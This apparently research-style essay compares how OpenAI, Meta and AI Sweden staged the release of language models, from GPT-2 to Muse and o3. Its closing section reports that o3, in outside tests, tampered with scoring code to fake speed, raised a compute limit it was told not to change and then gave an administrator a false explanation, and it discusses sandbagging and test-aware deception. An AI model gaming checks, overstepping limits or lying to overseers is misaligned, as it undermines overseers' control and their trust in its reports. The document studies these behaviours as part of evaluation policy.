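
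Leahy kept his model private after many people argued with him. He had also tested it properly, with OpenAI's help, and found it far weaker than he had thought. *Addendum* (2019) compares the two models on three standard collections of text using perplexity, the usual measure, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while Leahy's model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He still worried that somebody could use it as a shortcut to a better one, and he believed the faults in his setup were easy to fix.

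Leahy's figures show why counting replications can be misleading. His model had the right number of parameters, and he had at least as much computing power as OpenAI and followed the published paper as closely as he could, but small differences in training ruined the result. Some of the groups OpenAI had spoken with may have had equally poor copies.

Two students at Brown University published a much better copy on 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate in *OpenGPT-2* that the computing for their 1.5-billion-parameter model would have cost about $50,000, though Google provided it free, as it had for Leahy. They adapted Grover's published code, changed few of its settings, and rebuilt the training data from Reddit links. Their model's perplexity was similar to the original's on most test collections. They put the weights online, with a web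 page where anyone could try the model.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students with no earlier experience with language models, rebuilt GPT-2. Their inexperience was central to their argument that OpenAI's delay could not work, since the delay depended on GPT-2 being hard to rebuild. Gokaslan and colleagues also argued that publishing their model would help defenders, because large language models were the best tool for recognising text from other large language models. OpenAI gave the same reason for release in November.

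AVID (2023), a public database of weaknesses in AI systems, includes the Brown replication because someone with the same skills and resources but bad intentions could have done it too. The resources were not hard to get. Leahy wrote that Google's programme had not asked him for rigorous qualifications or a formal application.

### What withholding still achieved

OpenAI had expected others to rebuild GPT-2. It said in February that some researchers had the technical ability, but that its strategy would initially limit how many organisations could do so and give the field more time for discussion. By that modest standard, the delay worked for a while. The public had no comparable model for about six months, and in that time OpenAI found its partners, other laboratories debated what to publish, and researchers began work on detection.

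OpenAI's eleven-week wait between the Brown release and its own final release is harder to justify as protection against harm. In the two-period illustration, q (the chance of a leak or a comparable release) was now one, so waiting could no longer prevent any harm, however dangerous the model was and however good the tests were. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the replications had made withholding the model pointless.

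They were mostly right about GPT-2 itself, though the delay may have kept the model from people who would have used OpenAI's official release but would not have looked for a student project. OpenAI also used the time to finish its detector and could watch whether the 774-million-parameter version caused trouble. But it could have kept studying these questions after publishing the full model.

The cost of training fell quickly in the following years. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how Andrej Karpathy's program could retrain the smallest version at that price. OpenAI could not have kept a model of this kind scarce for long, whatever it did in 2019.

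### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics objected within a day of the first announcement. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, listed their objections in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), including the charge that OpenAI was stirring up media hype. Howard set out the case for releasing the model because he thought that side had received little thoughtful attention, but he did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it. He agreed that judging malicious use takes a team from several fields with a deep knowledge of their history.

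The suspicion that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity has lasted. John Thickstun used GPT-2 as his example in *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* (2026), where he argues that investors take warnings about a model's danger as a sign of its power. Withholding GPT-2 certainly brought it more attention. OpenAI also admitted that it had chosen its published samples by hand, though it thought them fairly typical. On the other hand, its announcement mentioned "concerns about malicious applications", and the claim that the model was too dangerous to share came from headlines. OpenAI also worked with partners whose findings might have embarrassed it and followed up for nine months, which a company that wanted only attention would have had little need to do. But nothing OpenAI published rules out that it was sincerely worried and also enjoyed the publicity.

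The Batch reported that OpenAI's decision had angered many in the field, because nobody could reproduce the results without the code and the details of training. The Brown students' experience supports this complaint. They had to guess how OpenAI had filtered its data, and they tried several times to put questions to GPT-2's developers but could not reach them. Leahy also had to guess, and guessed wrong. Both projects depended on free computing time from Google, and researchers without it had to use the smaller models. OpenAI's partnerships helped four institutions that it had picked.

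OpenAI had already called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Its 2018 charter had said that safety concerns would reduce its publishing in future. OpenAI pointed out that biologists and computer security researchers had long debated what to publish, and it thought AI researchers would eventually have to do the same. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the choice more firmly. It argued that comparisons with Photoshop were too comforting, because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

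This reply treats GPT-2 as practice for later models, so it holds even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. The practice had some success, since MIT Technology Review found people who praised OpenAI for starting the discussion. But a false alarm can make the next warning less credible. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later at Anthropic, looked back on the decision in an essay that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*. He compares forecasts of AI risk to bets on a financial market, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

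### Which findings changed a decision

Replication by others seems the most likely factor to have changed one of OpenAI's release decisions. In February 2019, OpenAI released only the smallest GPT-2 model and did not promise to release more. By May, it was releasing the second and planning for the rest, and it cited others' ability to train similar systems among its reasons.

The evidence about persuasion had less effect in August. It made OpenAI more cautious in general, but OpenAI still released the 774-million-parameter version. The added caution had no obvious effect, though it may have delayed the full model a little. OpenAI said then that it expected to publish the full model in a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind.

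From then on, release was the default, and a finding could change the outcome only by stopping it. Cornell's scores by model size were the only partner result that OpenAI said had moved it towards releasing the full model, but they supported a plan that was already in place. OpenAI never said what score would have led it to hold back, so there is no way to tell whether a gain of 0.6 on the last step up in model size would have made any difference.

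CTEC's result, by contrast, was a reason not to release the full model, but OpenAI released it anyway. One could defend this because extremists could already fine-tune the public versions, but OpenAI did not compare the full model with those versions in its announcement. OpenAI did not make its detection standard a condition for release either. In August, it thought that a working detector would need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, but in November it released the full model with a detector that caught about 95 per cent.

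The lack of known misuse was the evidence OpenAI was least able to check. It probably still mattered more than any of the partners' studies, since OpenAI cited it in both August and November, and a serious incident would have been hard to ignore.

### What other laboratories did next

Several developers copied the approach while GPT-2's release was still under way. In May 2019, Hugging Face, then a small company that built language software, published a conversational demonstration based on GPT-2 and decided not to release its large version of the model. The same month, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, which writes fake news articles and can also help detect them. The researchers withheld Grover's larger versions at first but published its code, which made it easier for the Brown students to replicate GPT-2.

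AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator HAIM, on the grounds that Grover and GPT-2 models of that size were already public. Under such a rule, the limit rises for every developer as soon as one releases a larger model. In September 2019, Salesforce published the full weights of CTRL, a text generator with 1.63 billion parameters that lets users set the style or subject of the output. CTRL was slightly larger than the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI was still withholding. By then, Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters.

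The informal agreement on small public versions had lasted only a few months, but closed or limited access became more common in the years after GPT-2. Solaiman, who had worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI, showed this by plotting language models by date and size on her six-level scale. Models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed towards the open end, while larger ones, especially from big companies, tended to be closed. Google and DeepMind most often kept their systems entirely private, and OpenAI most often restricted access without closing it completely.

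The timing alone does not show that GPT-2 caused the change. Solaiman suggests that more powerful models may need more safeguards, and notes that her data also reflect the growing number of large companies able to build such models and keep them closed. These companies also had commercial reasons for secrecy. Her chart does not cover every model, and it sorts them by size, which is only a rough guide to danger. Even the full GPT-2 was small by her dividing line, and developers continued to publish models of that kind.

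The larger models that stayed open came mostly from groups founded to be open, such as EleutherAI and BigScience. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in 2025. Meta, with OPT-175B, is the main exception among the large companies in Solaiman's data.

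## Meta, 2022 to 2026

When Pineau stated her principle in October 2023, Meta had released four well-known language models in about fifteen months, on very different terms. Some of those decisions fit the principle closely, but others make more sense as responses to bad publicity, a leak or competitors.

| Date | Model | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Weights, for approved researchers |
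| November 2022 | Galactica | A public demo, withdrawn within days |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Weights, for approved researchers, until they leaked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Weights, for almost anyone, including businesses |
| Mid-2024 | Chameleon | Weights, without image generation |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Hosted access only |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Weights |

### OPT-175B, for researchers who applied

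Meta announced OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 3 May 2022. Meta trained it to perform about as well as GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through an API. Anyone could download the smaller versions with up to 30 billion parameters, and Meta planned to release a 66-billion-parameter version later. Outsiders had to apply for access to the full model. Meta considered applications from researchers in universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories, and did not allow commercial use.

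Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) describes the risks of large language models as "still not well understood" and argues that researchers need direct access to the models to find ways of detecting and reducing harm. Pineau, one of the project's advisers on responsible conduct, gave similar reasons a year and a half later.

Meta already knew of several faults in the model. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) gave it 10,000 opening phrases and sampled 25 continuations of each. It produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. On a test that pairs stereotyped sentences with opposite ones, it chose the stereotyped sentence 69.5 per cent of the time, against 67.2 per cent for GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues suspected that unmoderated social media discussions in the training data caused these faults. They knew of remedies but did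 not apply them because they wanted to reproduce GPT-3. They called the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and limited access so that researchers could measure its shortcomings before companies put it to wider use.

By late July, Meta (2022) had received more than 4,500 requests and admitted 668 organisations and individuals in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. It favoured applicants with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed plan. An employee checked each application by hand before Meta sent a download link.

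Meta screened the researchers who applied, but it didn't direct them towards the model's risks. It listed eleven subjects that applicants wanted to study, such as protein design, quantum physics and translation. Only one, bias in survey interviews, was plainly about the kind of harm that Zhang and colleagues had measured. Meta said it would collect feedback before considering access beyond research, but did not say what feedback would lead it to widen access or stop.

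### Galactica, for everyone and then not

Meta opened Galactica to the public at launch, on 15 November 2022, with an online demo that it urged everyone to try, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*. Meta had trained the model on 48 million papers, textbooks and other reference works to help scientists find and summarise knowledge.

Scientists soon found that Galactica wrote convincing nonsense. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* describes articles that sounded authoritative but had no research behind them, and citations that credited real scientists with nonexistent papers. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, called this dangerous. Searches for "racism", "queer theory" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of automatic filters. Meta seems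 to have prepared more thoroughly for offensive text than for plausible falsehoods, though researchers had documented both problems in earlier models.

Meta took the demo down on 17 November. In a statement reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), Meta thanked people for their feedback and said that the models remained available to researchers. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, defended Galactica and complained about its reception.

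This was staged release in reverse, from a wide audience to a narrower one, but it was incomplete. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, found that anyone could still get the model's code twelve days later. Meta could monitor and correct the part it had withdrawn, but not the code.

The demo does support OpenAI's argument for learning from wide use. Two days of public testing exposed a serious weakness, and Meta could switch the demo off because it hosted it. Withdrawing the demo may not have prevented much harm, however. In a later update to *Danger to science*, The Decoder (2022) noted that the feared flood of AI-written falsehoods had not yet appeared, and that researchers might turn to general language models that were even less accurate. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which also invents references, at the end of the same month.

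### LLaMA and the leak

Meta again required researchers to apply for access with LLaMA, which it announced on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta would decide on access case by case, for the same kinds of researchers as before and for non-commercial use only. The terms were stricter than OPT's in one respect, because even the smallest LLaMA model required an application. Meta named bias, toxic comments and invented facts as problems that needed more research, and published test results for bias and toxicity.

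On 3 March, someone posted a copy of the weights for anyone to download. An engineer who compared it with the official version told The Verge that the two matched. In The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, Pineau said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Meta asked websites to remove copies, according to *Meta and Microsoft Unveil the Next Generation of 'Llama'* (2023). But the company said it had handled LLaMA the same way as earlier models and did not plan to change its strategy, Reuters reported in The Express Tribune.

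A leak was likely under this arrangement, because Meta gave every approved applicant a complete copy. If it admitted 668 recipients, as it had for OPT-175B by July 2022, and each independently had a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 49 per cent. At one in two hundred, it would be over 96 per cent. Both per-recipient leak rates are invented. Careful screening lowers the risk from each recipient, but the total risk still rises as more are admitted.

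LLaMA was also easier to use than OPT-175B, which probably made it more tempting to share. OPT-175B needed 16 graphics processors, while the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA ran on a single data-centre processor that cost a few dollars an hour to rent. Meta reported that this version of LLaMA beat GPT-3 on many tests.

Observers disagreed about how dangerous the leak was. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, expected a wave of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that people had been predicting malicious use of language models for some time, but no cases had been documented. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, pointed out that most people lacked the hardware to run the largest version. She worried more that the leak would damage trust and make companies less willing to share models with researchers.

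In a June 2023 letter, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley accused Meta of apparently failing to make any meaningful assessment of the risk before releasing LLaMA. They accepted that open models could help with safety research and competition. But they thought Meta should have foreseen the leak, and asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and whether it had considered hosted access instead. They also reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needed money, while LLaMA wrote it.

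The senators were right that a leak was foreseeable. Meta had tested the model for bias and toxicity, but those tests could not show what would happen if strangers got the weights. But the letter, sent three months after the leak, reported little serious harm. Its examples were automated conversations on a dating app and a Stanford chatbot, built from LLaMA, that gave wrong and troubling answers. It raised fraud and cybercrime as harms that were easy to imagine. As with GPT-2, the small amount of reported harm is weak evidence of safety.

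### The same pattern in image generators

Restrictions on image generators had broken down even faster. In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and admitted users from a waiting list. On 10 August, Stability AI gave researchers access to its competing model, Stable Diffusion. The weights leaked before the company published them on 22 August. OpenAI dropped its waiting list on 28 September.

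Researchers had only twelve days to find a problem, report it and see whether the developer could fix it. The preview was a staged release in form, but Stability AI could hardly have learned much from it about the harm its model would do. According to the Senate letter, people later used Stable Diffusion to make violent and sexual images, including fake pornography of real people.

The Verge wrote that Stable Diffusion had "wrong-footed" OpenAI, and the timing suggests that it sped up the opening of DALL-E 2. But competition can't fully explain the opening, because OpenAI had started inviting a million people from the waiting list in July, before the Stable Diffusion preview, and it credited the final step to better filters and lessons from early users. At most, competition ended the waiting list, since OpenAI still kept DALL-E 2's weights on its own servers.

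### Llama 2

Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, less than five months after announcing LLaMA. Almost anyone could download them for free and use them for business. The licence required companies with hundreds of millions of users to make a separate arrangement, and prohibited using Llama 2 to train other models. Meta released models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a basic version and a chat version, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests.

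Meta knew more about Llama 2's harms than it had reported for LLaMA. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of safety research, describes several months of red-teaming in which 350 people from varied professions tried to provoke harmful answers on subjects such as human trafficking and privacy. Meta also paid outside firms to attack the chat models. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that human raters judged how the chat models and their open and closed competitors answered about 2,000 hostile prompts. They warn that the rating standards probably favoured Meta's models and that all testing had been in English.

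Meta also held back a fourth size, of 34 billion parameters, because it had not had enough time to red-team that model. Developers rarely give unfinished safety testing as the reason for delaying one model in a family. The delay mattered little because Meta published smaller and larger versions the same day.

When Meta announced Llama 2, it claimed that releasing the models openly was safer because outside developers could test them and help fix problems quickly (Meta, 2023). In February, Meta had cited the same need for outside research to justify giving access only to approved applicants.

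### Why Meta opened it

One explanation is that Meta understood the harms better by July. In a June interview, Zuckerberg said that Meta had put off the question of commercial use for the first LLaMA and had time since then to do much more work on safety. He also said Meta had learned from outsiders who fine-tuned LLaMA to make it safer. The red-teaming and the delay of the 34-billion-parameter model support his account.

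But most of the safety work on Llama 2 concerned the chat versions. Meta also published the base versions, which lacked the training that made the chat models refuse requests. Anyone could also remove that training from the chat models, and according to Casper and colleagues, Meta had not reported any adversarial fine-tuning before release. The red-teamers had mostly shown how Llama 2 would behave when users left its safeguards in place.

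The restricted stage of LLaMA, which lasted about a week before the leak, also produced few results that Meta could point to. When Meta announced Llama 2, it cited more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA and praised what researchers had built with it, but reported no findings from them about bias, toxicity or invented facts, the three problems it had named in February.

A second argument for opening Llama 2 was that the harm would be small, however well anyone understood it. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* reports that Zuckerberg defended openness by pointing to the limited abilities of current systems and the larger models of OpenAI and Google. The leak strengthened this argument because wrongdoers could already get LLaMA. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the largest LLaMA scored 63.4, the largest Llama 2 scored 68.9, and GPT-4 scored 86.4. The test measures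 general ability, not danger, but Llama 2's gain of 5.5 points over LLaMA suggests a modest marginal risk.

However, the leak did not force Meta to open its next model, Llama 2. Nobody outside Meta had yet published the new weights, and Meta could have hosted the model as OpenAI hosted GPT-4. In the two-period illustration, the leak had raised q to one only for LLaMA.

Competition better explains why Meta wanted to give Llama 2 away. The leaked LLaMA was of little use to law-abiding companies because its licence prohibited commercial use, and Zuckerberg said reputable companies were respecting that ban. Businesses that had avoided the leaked copy therefore gained most from the July release. Touvron and colleagues wrote that no earlier open model could replace products such as ChatGPT, and they presented Llama 2 as a possible substitute. On MMLU, Llama 2 came within about a point of GPT-3.5,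 the model behind the free version of ChatGPT.

Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, treated the release as a move in an AI arms race. Meta announced it with Microsoft, its preferred partner for distributing the model, and noted that its earlier free software had become standard across the industry. Zuckerberg also wanted the model to power Meta's own products, and expected outsiders' improvements to make those products better.

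Responsibility for the models had also moved within Meta. Pineau's research centre, FAIR, developed the first LLaMA, but Meta's generative AI team, which works on products, developed Llama 2 and Llama 3. So when Pineau described how "we" decide on releasing research, she was speaking most directly for FAIR, which had not released Meta's best-known open model.

The commercial explanation accounts for more of the decision, especially its timing and the permission for business use. Meta did substantial safety work, which delayed one version, but there is little evidence that the uncertainties Meta had cited for restricting LLaMA were resolved in the months after February.

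### The voice model and Chameleon

FAIR followed Pineau's principle more closely with two research results that could produce convincing fakes. She described both in Computer Weekly's *Executive interview* after Chameleon's release in mid-2024.

The first can imitate a person's voice from a recording a few seconds long. FAIR published the research but not the model because, Pineau said, no tool could reliably tell the imitation from the real voice. Her description fits Voicebox, which Meta announced in June 2023 but did not release. FAIR was also working on AudioSeal, which places an inaudible mark in generated speech so that software can recognise it later. Before publishing AudioSeal, FAIR shared it with a small group of outside academics to examine, much as Pineau had said it should do with uncertain work. She did not think such marks were mature enough yet to make the voice model safe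 to release.

Here FAIR gave outsiders early access to a defence but kept the dangerous model to itself. It already understood the main harm, that people would use the model to deceive others, so it needed a safeguard more than further study. Watermarks might provide one, but if FAIR published the weights, a fraudster could try to remove the mark or the step that adds it. A watermark would therefore be more useful on a hosted voice service than on a downloadable model.

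Chameleon processes text and images together, and the full model can produce both. After a risk analysis, FAIR disabled image generation before releasing the model because, Pineau said, "the safety measures are not mature enough". She was referring to safeguards against a harm Meta could already identify, whereas in 2023 she had spoken of the maturity of the work in cases where Meta did not know the harm.

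Marginal risk is a weaker reason for this restriction, because people who wanted to make fake images had been able to download Stable Diffusion for almost two years. Chameleon might have been better at some kinds of image, but Pineau did not say so in the interview. Meta may also have worried about its reputation, given the amount of abuse on its social networks, or wanted to avoid making an existing problem worse.

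Meta gave up little by holding these two results back. Both were research projects, and Pineau described Chameleon, with about 30 billion parameters, as a proof of concept for other teams to develop. A few months earlier, in April 2024, Meta had openly released Llama 3, which it also used to run its own assistant, Meta AI. The company was more open with the model that mattered most to its products than with its research, the opposite of what one would expect if openness depended only on how well it understood the harms.

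### From Behemoth to Muse

Meta became more guarded in 2025. Pineau left at the end of May after eight years, having become the public face of its open approach, according to Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025). On 30 July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in most respects, would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. AI Frontiers noted that by the end of August Meta had also delayed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, and had suggested that it might put future models behind paywalls.

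Zuckerberg's warning was about future systems and does not explain the delay of Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal had reported in May that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough to justify a release. If that is right, Meta held the model back because it was disappointing, and the delay is not evidence of caution about its harms.

The warning was consistent with what Zuckerberg had said in June 2023, when he argued for openness at AI's level of ability at the time and said that Meta would need to reconsider if AI approached superintelligence. Because he had announced this condition two years earlier, Meta probably didn't invent the safety reason in 2025 to cover a commercial change. But Meta had no superintelligent model in 2025, and its largest open model was in trouble, so the condition hardly seems to have been met.

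Meta also had growing commercial reasons to close its models. Training costs had risen, and competitors could build on anything Meta published. AI Frontiers suggests that only companies with another large source of income may be willing to give away frontier models, and perhaps only for a time. Meta had earlier described open source as a way to "control our own destiny", because it did not want to depend on another company's technology. Once it could build good models for its own products, it no longer needed to publish them to have that independence.

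On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, its first model under Alexandr Wang, the new head of its AI work (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026). Unlike the Llama models it succeeded, Muse Spark was closed. In August, Meta released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for lower barriers to open models in the United States (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, 2026).

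A company could keep its flagship model closed and release a companion model openly out of concern for either safety or competition, because its most capable model is likely to be both the most dangerous and the most valuable. The two motives would lead to different decisions about other models. Only a company worried about competitors would have a reason to withhold a powerful model with few dangerous abilities, and a company thinking only of its market might open an older model that was still dangerous as soon as it stopped earning money.

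In September 2026, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, ETV Bharat, 2026). The delay is better evidence of caution than the decision to keep Spark closed, since a delay normally loses a company users and revenue, while closing a model can protect both. But Zuckerberg mentioned it while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, days after the head of Anthropic had called for one, and an example of a company restraining itself helped his case. Outsiders could give the delay more weight if they knew what Meta's testers had found and what the company had changed before launching.

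## GPT-SW3 and o3

AI Sweden and OpenAI both let outsiders work with a new model before the public could, but on different terms. In January 2023, AI Sweden began giving researchers the weights of GPT-SW3, a language model for the Nordic languages, and let them use it in their own projects for months. In spring 2025, OpenAI kept o3 on its own servers and gave specialist testers a few weeks to look for particular dangers.

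### GPT-SW3's restricted stage

AI Sweden, the country's national centre for applied AI, worked with the research institute RISE and other Swedish partners to train GPT-SW3, a family of models with 126 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained the models mainly on text in Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic and English. AI Sweden wanted every sector in the country to be able to use them, but in *GPT-SW3 Pre-release*, Gillblad (2023) warned that people could use them to write hateful or misleading text, and that they might contain sensitive information and biases from their training data. He thought researchers could learn to reduce these problems only by trying the models on real tasks and sharing the results.

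AI Sweden had already invited its partner organisations to test the first version. The pre-release was for organisations and individuals working on language technology in the Nordic countries. According to AI Sweden, every applicant had to accept a licence, promise to avoid harmful uses and to share what they learned, and wait for manual approval. Approved applicants received the weights for research only. An early version of the project's paper, *GPT-SW3* (2023), lists four other large models with public weights, including BLOOM, that already allowed commercial use.

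The final version of *GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2024) reports that the restricted stage lasted about six months and "showed no significant flaws or adversarial effects". AI Sweden then let anyone download the models, change them and sell products based on them. *Open release of GPT-SW3* (Sahlgren, 2023) announced this on 16 November 2023, almost ten months after the pre-release began. Neither source explains why the two periods differ. The testing may have ended in the summer, but the licence history in AI Sweden's *gpt-sw3-356m* (2023) shows no new licence until 15 November.

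Neither Ekgren and colleagues nor Sahlgren says how many people applied, how many AI Sweden approved or what they found. Sahlgren writes only that AI Sweden collected feedback and that, on this basis, open release was the natural next step. AI Sweden's *Building GPT-SW3* slides quote two participants, both pleased. One welcomed the democratisation of language models, and the other expected models that run on an organisation's own computers to be important for government bodies. Meta had at least published how many applicants it admitted to OPT-175B and what they wanted to study.

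Organisations in a separate project did report faults. Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, spent about 6.1 million kronor on trials of GPT-SW3 in the public sector and industry between September 2022 and September 2024, according to its *GPT-SW3*. The partners included a hospital, a regional government and an insurance company, which wanted to use the model for tasks such as summarising and classifying text. Several found that it performed worse than other models, or met legal and technical obstacles. The project plan in Sahlgren (2022), *GPT-SW3*, has nine parts, including one on gender equality and ethics but none on misuse.

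### When testers report nothing

Ekgren and colleagues counted the lack of reported flaws as a positive outcome and a reason to publish the weights. As with OpenAI's search for misuse of GPT-2, the strength of that reason depends on how likely the testers were to report a serious flaw if there was one.

Suppose that 30 people independently test a model that has a 20 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If each tester has a 10 per cent chance of finding and reporting the flaw, there is only a 4 per cent chance that all 30 miss it. Their silence then lowers the probability of a flaw from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if each has only a 2 per cent chance, all 30 will miss the flaw more than half the time, and their silence lowers the probability only to 12 per cent. (These numbers are invented, since AI Sweden's are unknown.)

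GPT-SW3's testers would probably have noticed faults that any user runs into, such as nonsense or unprompted abuse. They were much less likely to discover how good the model was at producing propaganda, because they would learn almost nothing about that without trying to produce some. They had applied because they wanted to use a Nordic language model, they had promised not to use it harmfully, and AI Sweden had asked them in general terms what worked and what did not.

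A better argument for publishing GPT-SW3 was that its marginal risk was low. By November 2023, anyone could already download Llama 2 or Falcon, another large open-weight model. On 13 English-language tests, the largest GPT-SW3 got 49.7 per cent of answers right on average, against 51.6 per cent for GPT-3, then three years old. It predicted Swedish, Danish and Norwegian text better than Falcon did, so any harm it added would mostly have been false or abusive text in those languages. Nordic researchers were well placed to measure this harm, but Ekgren and colleagues don't mention any study of it. They called the debate about apocalyptic risks from AI "greatly exaggerated" and worried more about a few companies controlling the technology, which may be why they accepted modest evidence of safety.

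### The shorter tests of o3

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times, which had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one of them called this reckless (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Another source said that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work (Windows Central, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*).

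The sources also criticised OpenAI's testing methods, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI had committed to specialised misuse tests, which can involve fine-tuning a model to see whether it could help with biological weapons, but it had done this only with older, less capable models. It also tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

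OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required tests with fine-tuning.

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had 15 days with early versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini, according to OpenAI's system card (safety report) for the two models. The Decoder reports three weeks, which would match if OpenAI counted working days. METR called this "a relatively short time" in a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It had tried o3 only with simple scaffolds (the software through which a model uses tools and takes actions) and expected more effort to bring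 out higher performance. METR did not mean that it had less time than for OpenAI's earlier model o1, according to the correction in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*.

Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates how much testing time fell. The six months covers all the testing of GPT-4, while the few days, or METR's 15, may cover only one group's work on a later model. Testers can also have early access for a long time but little time with the finished product. OpenAI states in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outsiders had snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before launch. Windows Central cites a 2024 report that OpenAI's own safety team had little time to test that model and that the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests. Both accounts can be true, but eight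 sources and METR's own statement are good evidence that testers had less time than they wanted.

### What o3's testers found

METR estimated that o3 had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. This was more than other public models could do. In about 1 per cent of its attempts, o3 cheated by manipulating the score instead of doing the task. When asked to make code run faster on a graphics processor, o3 tampered with the scoring program in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the timer so that the code seemed to take almost no time.

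Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave o3 100 computing credits for a job that needed more and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and gave a false explanation when an administrator later asked about it. Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3 on hacking challenges. The model solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded that it would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help.

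METR did not think its results showed a significant catastrophic risk, and Apollo considered catastrophic harm from o3's scheming unlikely, so neither gave OpenAI a strong reason to hold the model back. But METR learned more about o3's misbehavior in 15 days than AI Sweden has reported about GPT-SW3's from its whole restricted stage. METR knew what it was looking for and already had the tests. More time would probably have helped METR a good deal, whereas extending AI Sweden's restricted stage unchanged would have revealed little about misuse.

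### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What a researcher can find out | What the researcher can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, with safeguards on | How the product answers ordinary and hostile requests | Abilities behind the refusals |
| Prompts, with safeguards off and the model's written reasoning visible | What the model can do, and some kinds of deception | What further training could add |
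| Fine-tuning | How dangerous the model could become in hostile hands | The internal causes of its behaviour |
| Full weights | All of the above, and how the model works inside | How well the developer's monitoring of hosted users works |

Testers can compare models using only prompts. For o3, OpenAI showed outside testers answers from four models side by side, without naming the models, and asked which was the least safe. The testers generally rated o3 safer than o1 on requests involving images. But a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be capable of explaining it, and this kind of test cannot detect that capability.

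OpenAI let testers in cybersecurity and biology use versions of GPT-5 with and without safeguards (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). Several groups could also read the model's reasoning, the text it writes for itself before it answers, to look for scheming or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs but warned that the outputs might not reveal it.

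Apollo Research (2026) argues that this problem is growing because a deceptive model that can recognise a test could behave well until release. It wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internals so they can look for signs that it recognises a test even when its written reasoning contains none.

Tests that include fine-tuning matter most before the release of an open-weight model. They matter less for a closed model like o3, but they still matter because someone could steal its weights and companies often sell fine-tuning as a service.

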